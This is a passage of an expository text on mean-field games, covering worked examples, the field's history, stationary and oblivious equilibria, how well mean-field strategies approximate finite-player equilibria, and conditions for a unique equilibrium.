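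The expected final state is a weighted average of the starting point and the target. The target has more weight when the penalty for missing it is larger or there is more time to reach it.

The second step is consistency. If m₀ is the population's average starting point, averaging the last formula over all players gives an average final state of (m₀ + cT·s·m)/(1 + cT). In equilibrium this must equal m, so

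m = m₀ / (1 + cT(1 − s)).

With c = T = 1, s = ½ and m₀ = 1, the average final state is 2/3 and the target is 1/3. If everyone starts at 1 and aims for 1/3, players cover half the distance on average, so the average final state is 2/3. Half of that is 1/3, which matches the target.

Other forecasts do not come true. If the players expected the average to stay at 1, they would aim for ½ and finish at ¾ on average. If they expected ¾, they would finish at 0.6875. The equilibrium changes with s as follows, again with c = T = m₀ = 1:

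| s | Average final state m | Target s·m | What players want |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | to finish opposite the crowd |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | to finish at 0, wherever the others are |
| ½ | 2/3 | 1/3 | to finish at half the average |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | to finish with the crowd |

The formula for m is undefined when s = 1 + 1/(cT), which is 2 in this example, because the denominator is zero. This case is part of the question of when a game has exactly one mean-field equilibrium.

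The noise does not affect m, but it affects the rest of the distribution and the cost. Suppose c = T = 1 and the starting points have a normal distribution with variance v₀. The final states are also normal, with variance v₀/4 + σ²/2. Steering halves the initial differences between players, which divides their variance by four, and it removes half the variance the noise would otherwise add. With s = ½, the expected cost for a player who starts at 1 is 1/9 + 0.35σ². Without noise, the cost is 1/9, half from moving and half from the penalty for missing the target.

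This game is easy to solve because players care about the population only through one number. They usually care about it all along the way. Cardaliaguet solves an example in which investors have to buy or sell an asset by time T. An investor with inventory Q trades at speed α = dQ/dt, which is negative for a seller, and fast trading is expensive: it costs κα² per unit of time. The price drifts at θ times the average trading speed of all investors, so everybody's selling pushes it down. If there is no other cost to holding inventory, the average inventory E satisfies

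2κE″ + θE′ = 0.

The condition at the start is the investors' initial inventory. If the penalty for unsold inventory is very high, the condition at the end is zero inventory. When θ = 0, investors sell at a constant speed. When θ = 2κ and T = 1, they start selling about 2.7 times as fast as they finish, and have sold 62% by the halfway point. Each wants to sell before the others push the price down, so in equilibrium they all sell early and the price falls early. The price also moves randomly, which affects every investor at once. Such shocks would normally make the population's path random, but Cardaliaguet points out that the special structure of this problem prevents it.

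### Three origins

The hope that very large games might be easier to analyze than medium-sized ones is as old as game theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), quoted in Huang's *Mean Field Games* (2018), observes that "very great numbers are often easier to handle than those of medium size". It gives the example that an almost exact theory of a gas with 10²⁵ particles is incomparably easier than one of the solar system. Most early work on large games covered games in which everyone moves once. Economists, engineers and mathematicians extended it to games over time, working largely separately.

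In economics, Jovanovic and Rosenthal studied an infinite population of players who interact repeatedly and whose states change over time, in *Anonymous Sequential Games* (1986; journal version 1988). According to Bergin and Bernhardt (1989), Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists when the distribution of players' characteristics evolves without randomness. Bergin and Bernhardt extended the theorem to populations whose distribution is itself random. Huang remarks that Jovanovic and Rosenthal's strategies describe the population as a whole rather than individual behaviour. They specify the share of players that is in each state and takes each action, whereas later theories start from a rule that an individual can follow.

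Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, list road traffic and the control of transmission power in wireless networks among the problems that motivated them. In a standard Nash equilibrium, each device would need the state of every other device, which is impractical in a large network. They looked for strategies that need only local information and called their approach "Nash certainty equivalence". In control engineering, certainty equivalence means acting on an estimate as if it were the true value. Each player treats the predicted effect of the population as a given signal and solves a control problem. The prediction must match the effect that the players' strategies produce together.

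The 2006 paper already allows for several classes of players with different dynamics. It pairs a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for each class with a McKean–Vlasov equation, which describes a particle's random path when its motion depends on the path's own probability distribution. Physicists use such equations for large systems of interacting particles. The Fokker–Planck equation expresses the same information in terms of densities.

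The mathematicians Lasry and Lions coined the term "mean field games", according to Laurière. *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007) gives three examples from economics and finance in which many rational players with limited information respond to the overall state of the population. It describes the resulting equations as a new type and shows that they are essentially well posed, meaning that they have unique solutions.

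Huang describes two routes to the same equations. The mathematicians Lasry and Lions started with a Nash equilibrium among N players, each reacting only to their own noise, and let N grow. The engineers Huang, Malhamé and Caines started with a single player facing an infinite population, required the player's behavior to be consistent with the population's, and then asked how well the resulting strategy works among finitely many players. Huang considers the second route, which avoids solving the N-player game, more popular.

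### Stationary equilibrium

Many economic questions concern how an industry or a labour market looks in the long run, after the influence of its starting point has faded. To study these questions, economists often use a stationary equilibrium, in which the mean field stays constant. In an industry, for example, individual firms still grow and shrink, but the share of firms of each size does not change.

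Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, define stationary equilibrium for games without a final period, in which players discount future payoffs. A strategy μ and a distribution f form a stationary equilibrium if μ is optimal for a player who expects the distribution to remain at f forever, and f is invariant when players use μ, meaning that a population with distribution f in one period has the same distribution in the next. These are again the optimality and consistency conditions, but the strategy no longer depends on time, and there is only one distribution to find instead of a sequence.

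This example is adapted from a maintenance game in Huang's lecture. Each owner of a networked computer decides every week whether to update it. The computer's neglect level rises by 1 each week without an update. An update costs 4 and resets the level to 0 the following week. Because neglected computers endanger one another, an owner's weekly loss is their own computer's neglect level times the network's average level z. For simplicity, owners minimise their average weekly cost, without discounting.

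An owner who updates whenever the level reaches k has a cycle of k + 1 weeks and an average weekly cost of zk/2 + 4/(k + 1). If z = 1, this is 2.50 for k = 1, 2.33 for k = 2 and 2.50 for k = 3, so updating at level 2 is best. If everyone does this and a third of the computers are at each of the levels 0, 1 and 2, the average level is 1, as assumed, so this is a stationary equilibrium.

The equilibrium can be hard to reach. If owners expected z = 0.5, they would wait until level 3 to update, and the long-run average would be 1.5. If they expected 1.5, they would update at level 1, and the average would be 0.5. If each new forecast is the average produced by the last one, forecasts that start at either value alternate between 0.5 and 1.5 and never reach 1.

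The example also shows that a stationary equilibrium may not describe a population that starts from a different distribution. If all the computers were new in the same week and their owners followed the equilibrium strategy, the average would cycle through 0, 1 and 2 and never settle at 1, so the owners would have reason to change their strategy. Analysing this case requires the time-dependent equilibrium, which begins from the actual initial distribution. Huang's version avoids this cycling because computers deteriorate at random, so their update cycles drift apart.

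Economists used stationary equilibria well before anyone spoke of mean-field games. Adlakha and colleagues take the term "stationary equilibrium" from Hugo Hopenhayn's 1992 model of competing firms. A well-known macroeconomic example is S. Rao Aiyagari's 1994 model of households that save in case their income falls. Guo and Laurière explain that these households take the wage and the interest rate as given, although the combined savings and work of all households determine both.

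A stationary equilibrium need not exist when states have no upper limit. Adlakha and colleagues point out that firms may have an incentive to keep growing, in which case the distribution of sizes never settles. They rule this out with conditions that amount to decreasing returns to size. In one of their examples, firms invest to improve product quality, which otherwise deteriorates, and an equilibrium exists if each further improvement adds less to profit than the one before. Imposing a maximum size would also make the distribution settle, but it would hide the difference between an industry that stays fragmented and one that a few large firms come to dominate.

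### Oblivious equilibrium

Real industries have a finite number of firms, sometimes only a few dozen. Economists usually model them with Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy takes into account the current states of all its competitors. The number of situations a firm has to plan for then grows very quickly with the number of firms, as it did for the owners of the hundred batteries.

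Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2005), in *Oblivious Equilibrium*, proposed an approximation in which each firm considers only its own state and the long-run average state of the industry. Each firm's strategy must be optimal assuming the industry stays at that average, and the firms' strategies must together produce that average. The strategies are called oblivious because they ignore changes in the industry's state over time. Adlakha and colleagues call strategies that respond to these changes "cognizant".

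Oblivious equilibrium is closely related to stationary equilibrium but keeps the number of firms finite. In the infinite model, the distribution never changes, so a firm gains nothing by tracking it. With 20 firms, the distribution fluctuates, and a firm that tracked its rivals could do somewhat better. Weintraub and colleagues therefore derived a bound on the approximation error for any given number of firms. Their numerical experiments indicate that the method can be used to analyse many economic models that were previously too large to compute.

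The long-run average is of little use for predicting the first few years after a merger or a new regulation. *Nonstationary Oblivious Equilibrium* (Benkard, Jeziorski and Van Roy, 2008) addresses such cases by assuming that every firm knows the state of the whole industry at the start but does not update this knowledge afterwards. A firm's strategy can then depend on the time elapsed as well as on its own state, as in the time-dependent mean-field equilibrium.

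## How closely the limit matches a game with finitely many players

Every real population is finite, so a mean-field equilibrium matters only for what it implies about a game with N players. The mean-field strategy is a sensible recommendation and a plausible prediction if, when all N players adopt it, none could gain much by deviating. A separate question is whether the N-player game's own Nash equilibria approach mean-field equilibria as N grows. Guo and Laurière concentrate on the gain from deviating, partly because one can bound it without knowing whether the N-player game has an exact equilibrium. But convergence matters for predicting what a large population will do, because the players may have settled on an equilibrium that has no counterpart in the mean-field game.

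### Why one player gains little by deviating

Guo and Laurière state the basic theorem for games with finitely many states, actions and periods. They assume that rewards vary continuously with the mean field and that transition probabilities do not depend on it. If π̂ is the policy in a mean-field equilibrium, then for every ε > 0, it is an ε-Nash equilibrium for everyone to use π̂ once the population is large enough, provided that deviators are also limited to policies that depend only on time and their own state.

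To see why, let ν be the equilibrium mean field and let J(τ; ν) be the payoff from playing policy τ against it. Let J_N(τ) be the expected payoff of a player who uses τ in the N-player game when all the others use π̂.

1. The others move independently, each like the representative player. By the law of large numbers, the share of them in each state and taking each action is close to its mean-field value at every time, with an error of order 1/√N.
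2. The deviator is one player in N, so their behaviour moves each share by at most 1/N.
3. The deviator therefore almost always faces a distribution close to ν. Since rewards are continuous in the distribution, J_N(τ) differs from J(τ; ν) by at most some δ, which is the same for all policies τ and shrinks to zero as N grows.
4. It follows that J_N(τ) ≤ J(τ; ν) + δ ≤ J(π̂; ν) + δ ≤ J_N(π̂) + 2δ.

The middle inequality in the last step is the optimality condition, and it is the only place where the proof uses the fact that π̂ is an equilibrium policy. The theorem follows once N is large enough that 2δ < ε.

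The same argument covers a deviator who can observe the whole population. The other players' policies depend only on their own states, so they do not respond to the deviator, and the mean field already predicts most of what the deviator could observe. The argument does not cover groups that deviate together, because 1,000 players out of 10,000 can move a share by ten percentage points.

If rewards change at most in proportion to changes in the distribution, δ is of order 1/√N. Djete and Touzi (2026) report in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* that Huang, Malhamé and Caines obtained this rate for a general class of continuous-time games. Other guarantees are weaker. Yardim and colleagues list a 2013 result by René Carmona and François Delarue with an error of order N^(−1/(d+4)), where d is the dimension of the state space. Even with d = 1, halving that bound takes 32 times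 as many players, compared with four times as many at a rate of 1/√N.

A small example shows that 1/√N can be the true rate. Each player picks A or B. The payoff from A is the distance between ½ and the share of players who pick A, and the payoff from B is zero. Tossing a coin is a mean-field equilibrium, since both actions have zero payoff when exactly half the players pick A. But when N players toss coins, the share who pick A differs from ½ by about 0.4/√N on average, so a player gains about 0.2/√N by always picking A instead of tossing a coin.

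The limit matches smoother games much more closely. In the moving-target game with c = T = 1, s = ½ and no noise, suppose N players start at 1 and use the mean-field strategy, which takes each of them to 2/3 at a cost of 1/9. If a player's own position counts towards the average, that player can do better by moving slightly less far, because this shifts the average, and so the target, slightly towards them. Deviating lowers their cost by at most 2% with two players and 0.07% with ten. For large N, the maximum absolute saving is about 1/(144N²).

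Adding noise makes the other players' average differ from its forecast by an amount of order 1/√N, but this hardly affects the incentive to deviate. Because the penalty is quadratic, these errors add the same amount to the expected cost of every strategy for a player who cannot see the others. A player who can see them does a little better, but even one who knew their final average in advance could reduce its expected cost by only about σ²/(32N).

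### Guarantees for every player

Theorems about using the mean-field strategy in a finite game usually bound the expected gain from deviating, averaged over players' possible starting states. An average gain of 0.01 could mean that every player can gain 0.01, or that 1% of players can gain 1 and the rest nothing. Djete and Touzi prove that no player can gain much by deviating from the mean-field strategy, whatever states the players start in.

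Their main theorem concerns a one-period game. Each player starts in some state, chooses an action and reaches a final state that depends on private noise and on the distribution of all players' starting states, actions and final states. Because the final states depend on one another, the theorem requires that each responds less than one for one to a shift in the distribution. A player who deviates may base their action on everyone's starting state. The starting states need not be independent, as long as their distribution, together with that of the mean-field actions, converges as N grows.

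Which players the guarantee covers depends on how much influence an extreme player can have. If the dynamics limit each player's influence to order 1/N, the largest possible gain over the entire population goes to zero. Under more standard assumptions, outliers can have more influence. In a population of a million, someone with a thousand times the average wealth raises the average by 0.1%, but someone with a million times the average wealth doubles it. In this case, Djete and Touzi obtain a uniform guarantee for all players who start within a distance N^δ of the origin, for any δ below 1/p. Here p measures how strongly the dynamics react to outliers and is 1 if they react as an average does. As N grows, this region comes to include almost all players.

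The theorem does not specify how quickly the gain shrinks. Djete and Touzi prove similar results in continuous time for players who control their direction but not the size of the noise. They point out that if the possible states are bounded, the uniform guarantee is no stronger than earlier results.

### When chance differences grow

The proof above is simple because the players' movements do not depend on the population. In an epidemic or a traffic jam they do, and a chance difference between the actual distribution and the mean field then affects where everyone goes next. Yardim and colleagues measure this effect by a number L. If two populations use the same policy but have slightly different distributions, the difference between them grows by a factor of at most L in one step. Let eₜ be the expected difference between the N-player distribution and the mean field at time t, summed over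 all states. Each step multiplies the existing difference by at most L and adds new sampling noise, so

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + K/√N, and therefore eₜ ≤ (1 + L + … + Lᵗ)·K/√N,

where K is about 1.25 times the number of states. Suppose the game lasts H steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The exploitability of the mean-field strategy is then at most of order H²/√N if L is below 1, H³/√N if L = 1, and H²·Lᴴ/√N if L is above 1.

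These upper bounds can be far larger than the actual error. With 24 hourly decisions and L = 1, H³/√N falls below 24, the largest possible total reward, only when there are more than about 330,000 players. But the bounds do distinguish populations in which errors accumulate slowly from those in which they multiply. If movements do not depend on the population, differences never grow, so L is at most 1.

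The epidemic from the previous section belongs to both groups at different times. If everyone goes out and a share i of the population is infected, next week's share is 1.3i − 0.8i². This multiplies a small difference in i by 1.3 − 1.6i, which is above 1 while fewer than about 19% are infected. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 1% chance of being infected at the start. The number infected will typically differ from the expected ten by about three, or 30%, and this gap grows along with the outbreak. The gap later fades because the infected share settles near 37.5% wherever it started.

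Yardim and colleagues constructed a game in which any imbalance between the number of players on the left and right tends to grow until all players are on the same side. Each player starts on the left or the right with equal probability. Each round has two steps. In the first, players choose A or B and move to one of four further states (left-A, left-B, right-A or right-B) that record their side and choice, which makes six states in all. In the second, they collect a reward and move to the left or right for the next round. If a share x of the population started the round on the left, each player goes left with probability ½ + 8(x − ½), cut off at 0 and 1. The choice between A and B doesn't affect this probability.

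The reward for A is the size of the player's own side divided by the size of the larger side, and the reward for B is the size of the opposite side divided by the size of the larger side. A small additional term favours whichever action is less popular on the player's side. In an infinite population, exactly half the players are on each side in every round, so A and B give the same reward apart from this term. The only mean-field equilibrium is to choose each action with probability one half.

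In a finite population, the initial split is exactly even only by chance, and each round multiplies the imbalance by eight. The table shows the share on the larger side when the initial imbalance is one standard deviation, ignoring the new randomness in later rounds.

| Round | 10,000 players | 1 million players | 1 billion players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50.002% |
| After 1 | 54% | 50.4% | 50.01% |
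| After 2 | 82% | 53% | 50.1% |
| After 3 | 100% | 76% | 50.8% |
| After 4 | 100% | 100% | 56.5% |
| After 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Once all players are on the same side, they stay together. Choosing A then earns 1 point per round and choosing B earns 0, so tossing a coin earns only half a point per round on average. With a million players and 30 steps (15 rounds), coin-tossers earn about 9 points in a typical game, while a player who always picks A earns nearly 15.

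Yardim and colleagues prove that the exploitability of the mean-field strategy in this game grows in proportion to H unless N is at least of order 2ᴴ. At H = 30, 2ᴴ is about a billion, but this figure only illustrates the scaling, because the theorem is asymptotic and its explicit constants give no guarantee for such a short game. The table suggests that the true requirement is even higher, since a billion players typically end up on one side within ten steps. The proof also suggests that the finite game has a better solution that the mean-field analysis misses, a policy that stays the same over time and has an exploitability per step of at most order (log N)/H.

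For stationary equilibria, in which players discount each later step by a factor γ, exploitability is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N) if differences do not grow. If they can grow, Yardim and colleagues construct games, for any N and any γ above about 0.71, in which exploitability is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)). The exponent arises because discounting shrinks rewards while differences grow. If an initial imbalance of 1/√N doubles every two steps, it takes log₂N steps to affect the whole population. By then, discounting has multiplied the value of a reward by γ^(log₂N), which equals N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

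At γ = 0.71, the bound shrinks at close to the usual 1/√N rate. At γ = 0.9, multiplying the number of players by a million reduces the bound by 88%. At γ = 0.99, the exponent is 0.0145, so the same increase reduces the bound by only 18%, and halving it would take about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many players. Patient players in an unstable population can therefore have a substantial incentive to abandon the mean-field strategy at any realistic population size.

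### From finite equilibria to the limit

The N-player game may have exact equilibria that are very different from the mean-field strategy, even when that strategy is a very good approximate equilibrium. Whether such equilibria exist depends mainly on how players can react to one another.

If players cannot react to one another, limits of N-player equilibria are mean-field equilibria, as in one-shot games. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, call a strategy local if it depends only on time and the player's own state. The proof starts with an approximate equilibrium for each N in which all players use the same local strategy, with an error that shrinks to zero as N grows. Some subsequence of these strategies converges because the set of local strategies is compact. Payoffs converge too, and since the error vanishes, no player can gain by deviating in the limit. The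 proof requires costs that are continuous in the distribution and transition rates that change at most in proportion to changes in it.

Guo and Laurière note that researchers have studied this question more thoroughly in continuous time. Daniel Lacker (2016) proved that approximate equilibria converge to weak mean-field equilibria, in which the mean field itself can be random. His proof covered open-loop strategies, in which players respond to random shocks but not to what the others do. In 2020 he extended it to closed-loop strategies, in which players can respond to everyone's current state. Independent noise in each player's state matters here because a strategy that reacts sharply to a small deviation would also react to the noise.

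Such theorems assume a limit on each player's influence, and without one, convergence can fail even if no player reacts to the others. Graber's *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium* (2025) describes a family of games that have a unique mean-field equilibrium but additional equilibria when there are N players. In one of these games, everyone starts at 0 and has one unit of time to move. Moving to x costs x²/2 + σx, where σ is the average of y·|y| over the other players' final positions y, so players want to be on the opposite side from the others. In the mean-field equilibrium, everyone stays at 0. With an even number of players, it is also an equilibrium for half of them to move to N − 1 and the other half to −(N − 1). Each player faces one more player on the opposite side than on their own, and because influence grows with the square of the distance, that one extra player is enough to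 keep everyone that far from 0. The distance between the two groups therefore grows with the number of players.

Pierre Cardaliaguet, François Delarue, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions (2019) analysed closed-loop equilibria differently, using what they call the master equation. The pair of equations in the previous section describes one equilibrium path from one initial distribution. The master equation instead describes the value U(t, x, m) of being in state x at time t for every distribution m the population could have at that time. It combines the individual player's optimisation and the population's movement in a single equation.

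For the moving-target game, the equilibrium formulas give U directly if we restart the game at time t. Let r = T − t be the remaining time and m the population's current average position. Then

U(t, x, m) = ½ · c/(1 + cr) · (x − s·m/(1 + cr(1 − s)))² + (σ²/2) ln(1 + cr).

The fraction inside the brackets is the players' target when the current average is m. A single deviator has little influence on this target. With c = r = 1 and s = ½, the target is m/3, so if one of 1,000 players deviates by one unit, the average changes by 0.001 and the others' target changes by about 0.0003.

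If U is smooth in m, a single player changes everyone else's plans by an amount of order 1/N, and U nearly solves the equations of the N-player game. Cardaliaguet and his co-authors showed this by inserting U into those equations under the monotonicity condition of Lasry and Lions (roughly, that crowding makes a choice less attractive), which keeps U smooth however long the game lasts. On average over the players, the value functions of the N-player game then differ from U by an amount of order 1/N.

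The discrete-time version needs no derivatives. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz, 2025) studies games in which players choose their probabilities of moving to each state, and fast changes are costly. The value of a state is the lowest sum of the current cost and the expected value one step later, evaluated at the distribution that results when everyone uses the minimising strategy. The N-player equation has the same form, except that the next distribution is random, and this randomness fades as N grows.

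Höfer and colleagues prove that finite-player equilibria converge to the mean-field equilibrium without any monotonicity condition, provided that the horizon is short and the time steps are small. Both restrictions limit abrupt reactions. Even the finite game can have several Markov perfect equilibria when the time steps are large, but it has only one when they are small enough, because sudden changes of state are no longer worthwhile. Over a long horizon without monotonicity, the solution of the master equation can develop jumps, so a tiny change in the population's distribution may alter everybody's plans.

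### Cooperation that disappears in the limit

In repeated games, players can create such jumps deliberately. Doncel and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which all N players choose to cooperate or defect in every round. If a share m of them cooperates, a cooperator earns 2m and a defector earns 2m + 1. For any given m, a defector earns 1 more, but everyone earns 2 if all cooperate and only 1 if all defect. Players discount payoffs by a factor δ per round.

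Suppose everyone follows the rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever". A player who defects gains at most 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. If δ is at least ½, defecting brings no net gain, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium for every finite N. Doncel and colleagues call this rule "tit for tat", although it is harsher than the usual strategy of that name, which resumes cooperation once the other player does.

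In the mean-field game, one defector leaves the share of cooperators at exactly 1, so nobody retaliates and the defector earns 3 in every round instead of 2. The only mean-field equilibrium is therefore for everyone to defect, with a payoff of 1, although the finite games have a cooperative equilibrium with a payoff of 2 at every population size. This does not contradict the ε-Nash theorem, since universal defection is also an equilibrium of the finite games.

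It misses many others too. If players defect for the first k rounds and then cooperate under the same threat, their average discounted payoff is 1 + δᵏ, so each k gives a different equilibrium. The folk theorem for repeated games generalises this to any feasible outcome that all players prefer to repeating the one-shot equilibrium forever, provided they are patient enough. Doncel and colleagues write that the folk theorem "does not scale", because in an infinite population nobody notices a single deviation.

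The problem remains if players revise their choices one at a time, at random moments. Others then take a while to retaliate, but Doncel and colleagues show that cooperation is still an equilibrium for large N if the discount rate is below 1, where the unit of time is the average time between a player's revisions. At a discount rate of 0.1, permanent cooperation has a total cost of 10, and triggering retaliation raises it to at least 18.

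A known final date does not restore convergence either. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, it rules out cooperation, since everyone defects at the end and, reasoning backwards, at every earlier time. But Doncel and colleagues add a third action, "punish", which is a best response when everyone else punishes and is therefore a credible threat. Players can then cooperate early on and defect at the end, switching to punishing if anyone deviates.

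All these equilibria depend on players noticing a change of 1/N in the distribution, which noise may prevent. Suppose that each intended cooperation has a 1% chance of accidentally becoming a defection. Then there are about 100 accidental defections per round among 10,000 players, with a standard deviation of 10, and about 10,000 among a million players, with a standard deviation of 100. If players see only the total, one deliberate defection changes the probability that they retaliate by at most about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, whatever rule they use. This is 4 percentage points with 10,000 players and 0.4 with a million. If δ = 0.99, the loss from ending cooperation forever is 99 times the gain from one defection. The expected punishment is therefore at most about four times the gain with 10,000 players, which can be enough to deter defection, but at most about 0.4 times the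 gain with a million.

Economists call such results anti-folk theorems. Doncel and colleagues cite two examples, one by Hamid Sabourian (1990) for anonymous games with random outcomes, and one by Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky (2001) for games without anonymity. The common idea is that when noise hides individual actions, most players in a large population have little reason to choose anything but the action with the highest payoff in the current round.

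Convergence therefore depends on continuity in the population's distribution, as Doncel and colleagues remark. Here, the players' strategies must be continuous. "Cooperate only if everyone does" is discontinuous because it prescribes opposite actions at 100% and 99.9999% cooperation. If there is a limit, the same for all population sizes, on how sharply the others' behaviour can change with the distribution, then one player's influence on their behaviour vanishes as N grows. Noisy observation has the same effect because it blurs the threshold.

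Cooperation can survive in an infinite population if players punish only the deviator. Suppose players meet in random pairs and can see whether their partner has ever defected against someone with a clean record. They cooperate with partners with clean records and defect against the rest. A player who defects against a clean partner earns 3 once and 1 per round after that, instead of 2 in every round, so cooperation is again worthwhile if δ is at least ½. Population size no longer matters, because the record is part of the player's own state, and a mean-field model can include it.

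## When there is one mean-field equilibrium and when there are several

A mean-field model makes a definite prediction only if it has exactly one equilibrium. Some games have none. Games in which players avoid one another tend to have one, and games in which players want to do what the others do often have several.

### Existence and contraction

Guo and Laurière prove that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states, actions and periods and the rewards and transitions are continuous. They apply Kakutani's theorem to the map from a policy π to the set of best responses to the mean field that π produces. The set of all policies is closed, bounded and convex. Each set of best responses is nonempty, and it is convex because any mixture of optimal actions is also optimal. The last requirement follows from continuity. If a sequence of policies converges and best responses to their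 mean fields also converge, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the mean field that the limiting policy produces.

If payoffs are not continuous, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose going to a bar gives a payoff of 1 if less than half the population goes and −1 otherwise, while staying at home gives 0. If less than half go, everyone wants to go, and if half or more go, nobody does, so no share is an equilibrium. If the payoff from going instead fell continuously from 1 to −1 as the share rose, however steeply, it would be zero at some share, and that share would be an equilibrium.

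The contraction theorem makes stronger assumptions and proves uniqueness as well as existence. Each mean field must have exactly one best-response policy. That policy must change by at most L₁ times the change in the mean field, and the mean field that a policy produces must change by at most L₂ times the change in the policy. If L₁L₂ is below 1, each round of best responses brings any two mean fields closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one equilibrium then exists, and repeated rounds converge to it from any starting point.

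These assumptions, which Guo and Laurière call restrictive, hardly ever hold when players have finitely many actions. If randomising between actions is optimal, so is always choosing any one of them, which means a unique best response must be a pure policy. The best response cannot change continuously from one pure policy to another, so the theorem covers only games in which the same policy is best whatever the other players do.

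The contraction-mapping theorem is more useful when actions are continuous. In the moving-target game, a forecast m produces an actual average of (m₀ + cTs·m)/(1 + cT), so an error in the forecast is multiplied by cTs/(1 + cT). With c = 1 and s = 3, this factor is below 1 in games shorter than T = ½, because players have little time to act on their forecasts. *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games* (2014) uses the same theorem to prove that equilibria exist over short horizons for a general class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

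### Monotonicity

Lasry and Lions found a condition that ensures uniqueness over any horizon. In discrete time, it requires that transition probabilities do not depend on the mean field and that, for any two different mean fields ν and ν′ and at every time t,

Σ [rₜ(s, a, ν) − rₜ(s, a, ν′)] · [ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a)] < 0,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Roughly, rewards are lower where there are more players.

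To see why this allows only one equilibrium mean field, suppose (π, ν) and (π′, ν′) are both equilibria. Write ⟨r(ν), ν′⟩ for the sum of rₜ(s, a, νₜ)ν′ₜ(s, a) over all times, states and actions. Since transitions do not depend on the population, a player who uses π′ is in each state and takes each action with the probabilities in ν′, whatever the others do. If the others follow ν, this player's expected reward is therefore ⟨r(ν), ν′⟩. Neither equilibrium policy can be improved on, so

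⟨r(ν), ν − ν′⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨r(ν′), ν′ − ν⟩ ≥ 0.

Adding these gives ⟨r(ν) − r(ν′), ν − ν′⟩ ≥ 0. If ν and ν′ differed, monotonicity would make the left side negative, so ν = ν′. The two policies can then differ only in states that nobody reaches.

The simplest monotone reward is a congestion reward, r(s, a, ν) = r⁰(s, a) − λν(s, a) with λ > 0. The r⁰ terms cancel, and the sum in the condition becomes −λ Σ (ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a))², which is negative unless ν = ν′. The two-channel game has this form with a different λ for each channel. For two distributions in which shares x and x′ of the devices use channel A, the sum is −3(x − x′)², so the only equilibrium has 2/3 of the devices on channel A.

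Monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for a unique equilibrium. The three-week epidemic falls outside the theorem because the risk of infection depends on the mean field, yet it has only one equilibrium. Whatever the others do, going out in week 1 costs a healthy person at least 0.48 on average, while staying at home costs 0.3. Everyone therefore stays at home in week 1, and the rest of the equilibrium follows as before.

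### Displacement monotonicity

In continuous time, the Lasry–Lions condition for a final cost g is that ∫ (g(x, m) − g(x, m′)) d(m − m′)(x) is never negative. It compares how many players the two populations have at each position. Displacement monotonicity compares the positions of individual players instead. Pair each player's position X in the first population with a position X′ in the second. As *Quantitative convergence for displacement monotone mean field games with controlled volatility* (2023) defines it, the condition is that

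E[(∂ₓg(X, m) − ∂ₓg(X′, m′)) · (X − X′)] ≥ 0

for every such pairing. In other words, if players move from one arrangement to another, the marginal cost of going further in the same direction rises on average.

Neither Lasry–Lions monotonicity nor displacement monotonicity implies the other. A final cost that does not depend on the population satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition, but it is displacement monotone only if it is convex in the player's position. The Lasry–Lions approach usually requires the cost of moving to be separate from the effect of the crowd. *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (2021) proves uniqueness over any time horizon for games in which the two interact. Guo and Laurière note that these games include models of crowd motion. *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (2022) proposes two further conditions.

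### Testing the conditions on the moving-target game

With c = T = 1, the final cost is ½(x − s·m)², where m is the average final state. For two populations with averages m and m′, the Lasry–Lions integral is −s(m − m′)², so the condition holds for s ≤ 0, when players do not want to follow the crowd. The integral is allowed to be zero here because each forecast has only one best response. For displacement monotonicity, the expected value is E[D²] − s(E[D])², where D = X − X′. This is never negative if s ≤ 1, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average.

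The equilibrium average is m = m₀/(2 − s), and best responses multiply an error in the forecast by s/2. This allows a comparison of all three conditions with the actual number of equilibria:

| s | Lasry–Lions monotone | Displacement monotone | Contraction | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ −2 | yes | yes | no | one |
| −2 < s ≤ 0 | yes | yes | yes | one |
| 0 < s ≤ 1 | no | yes | yes | one |
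| 1 < s < 2 | no | no | yes | one |
| s = 2 | no | no | no | none if m₀ ≠ 0, infinitely many if m₀ = 0 |
| s > 2 | no | no | no | one |

Graber describes a criterion for games in which the population affects each player only through one number. There is at most one equilibrium if the forecast of that number minus the resulting value always rises, or always falls, as the forecast increases. Here the difference is (1 − s/2)m − m₀/2, where m is the forecast, so the criterion holds for every s except 2.

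At s = 2 and m₀ = 1, a forecast of m leads to an actual average of m + ½, so no forecast comes true. If m₀ = 0 instead, a forecast of m leads to an average of m, so every forecast comes true. *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems* (2014) uses this game to show that an equilibrium may not exist.

The problem in this game is that the average can be any number, whereas with finitely many states and actions the set of possible mean fields is bounded. The result still changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose everyone starts at 1, there is no noise, and nobody can move faster than 10. Then there is an equilibrium in which everyone moves at speed 10 and finishes at 11, but the speed limit alone determines this prediction.

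An equilibrium also exists if the cost of speed grows fast enough. The existence theorem in *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems* requires the cost of effort, which here means speed, to grow faster than the other costs, but in this example both are quadratic. If the cost of speed a were a⁴/4 instead of a²/2, there would be an equilibrium in which players who start at 1 finish at about 2.32.

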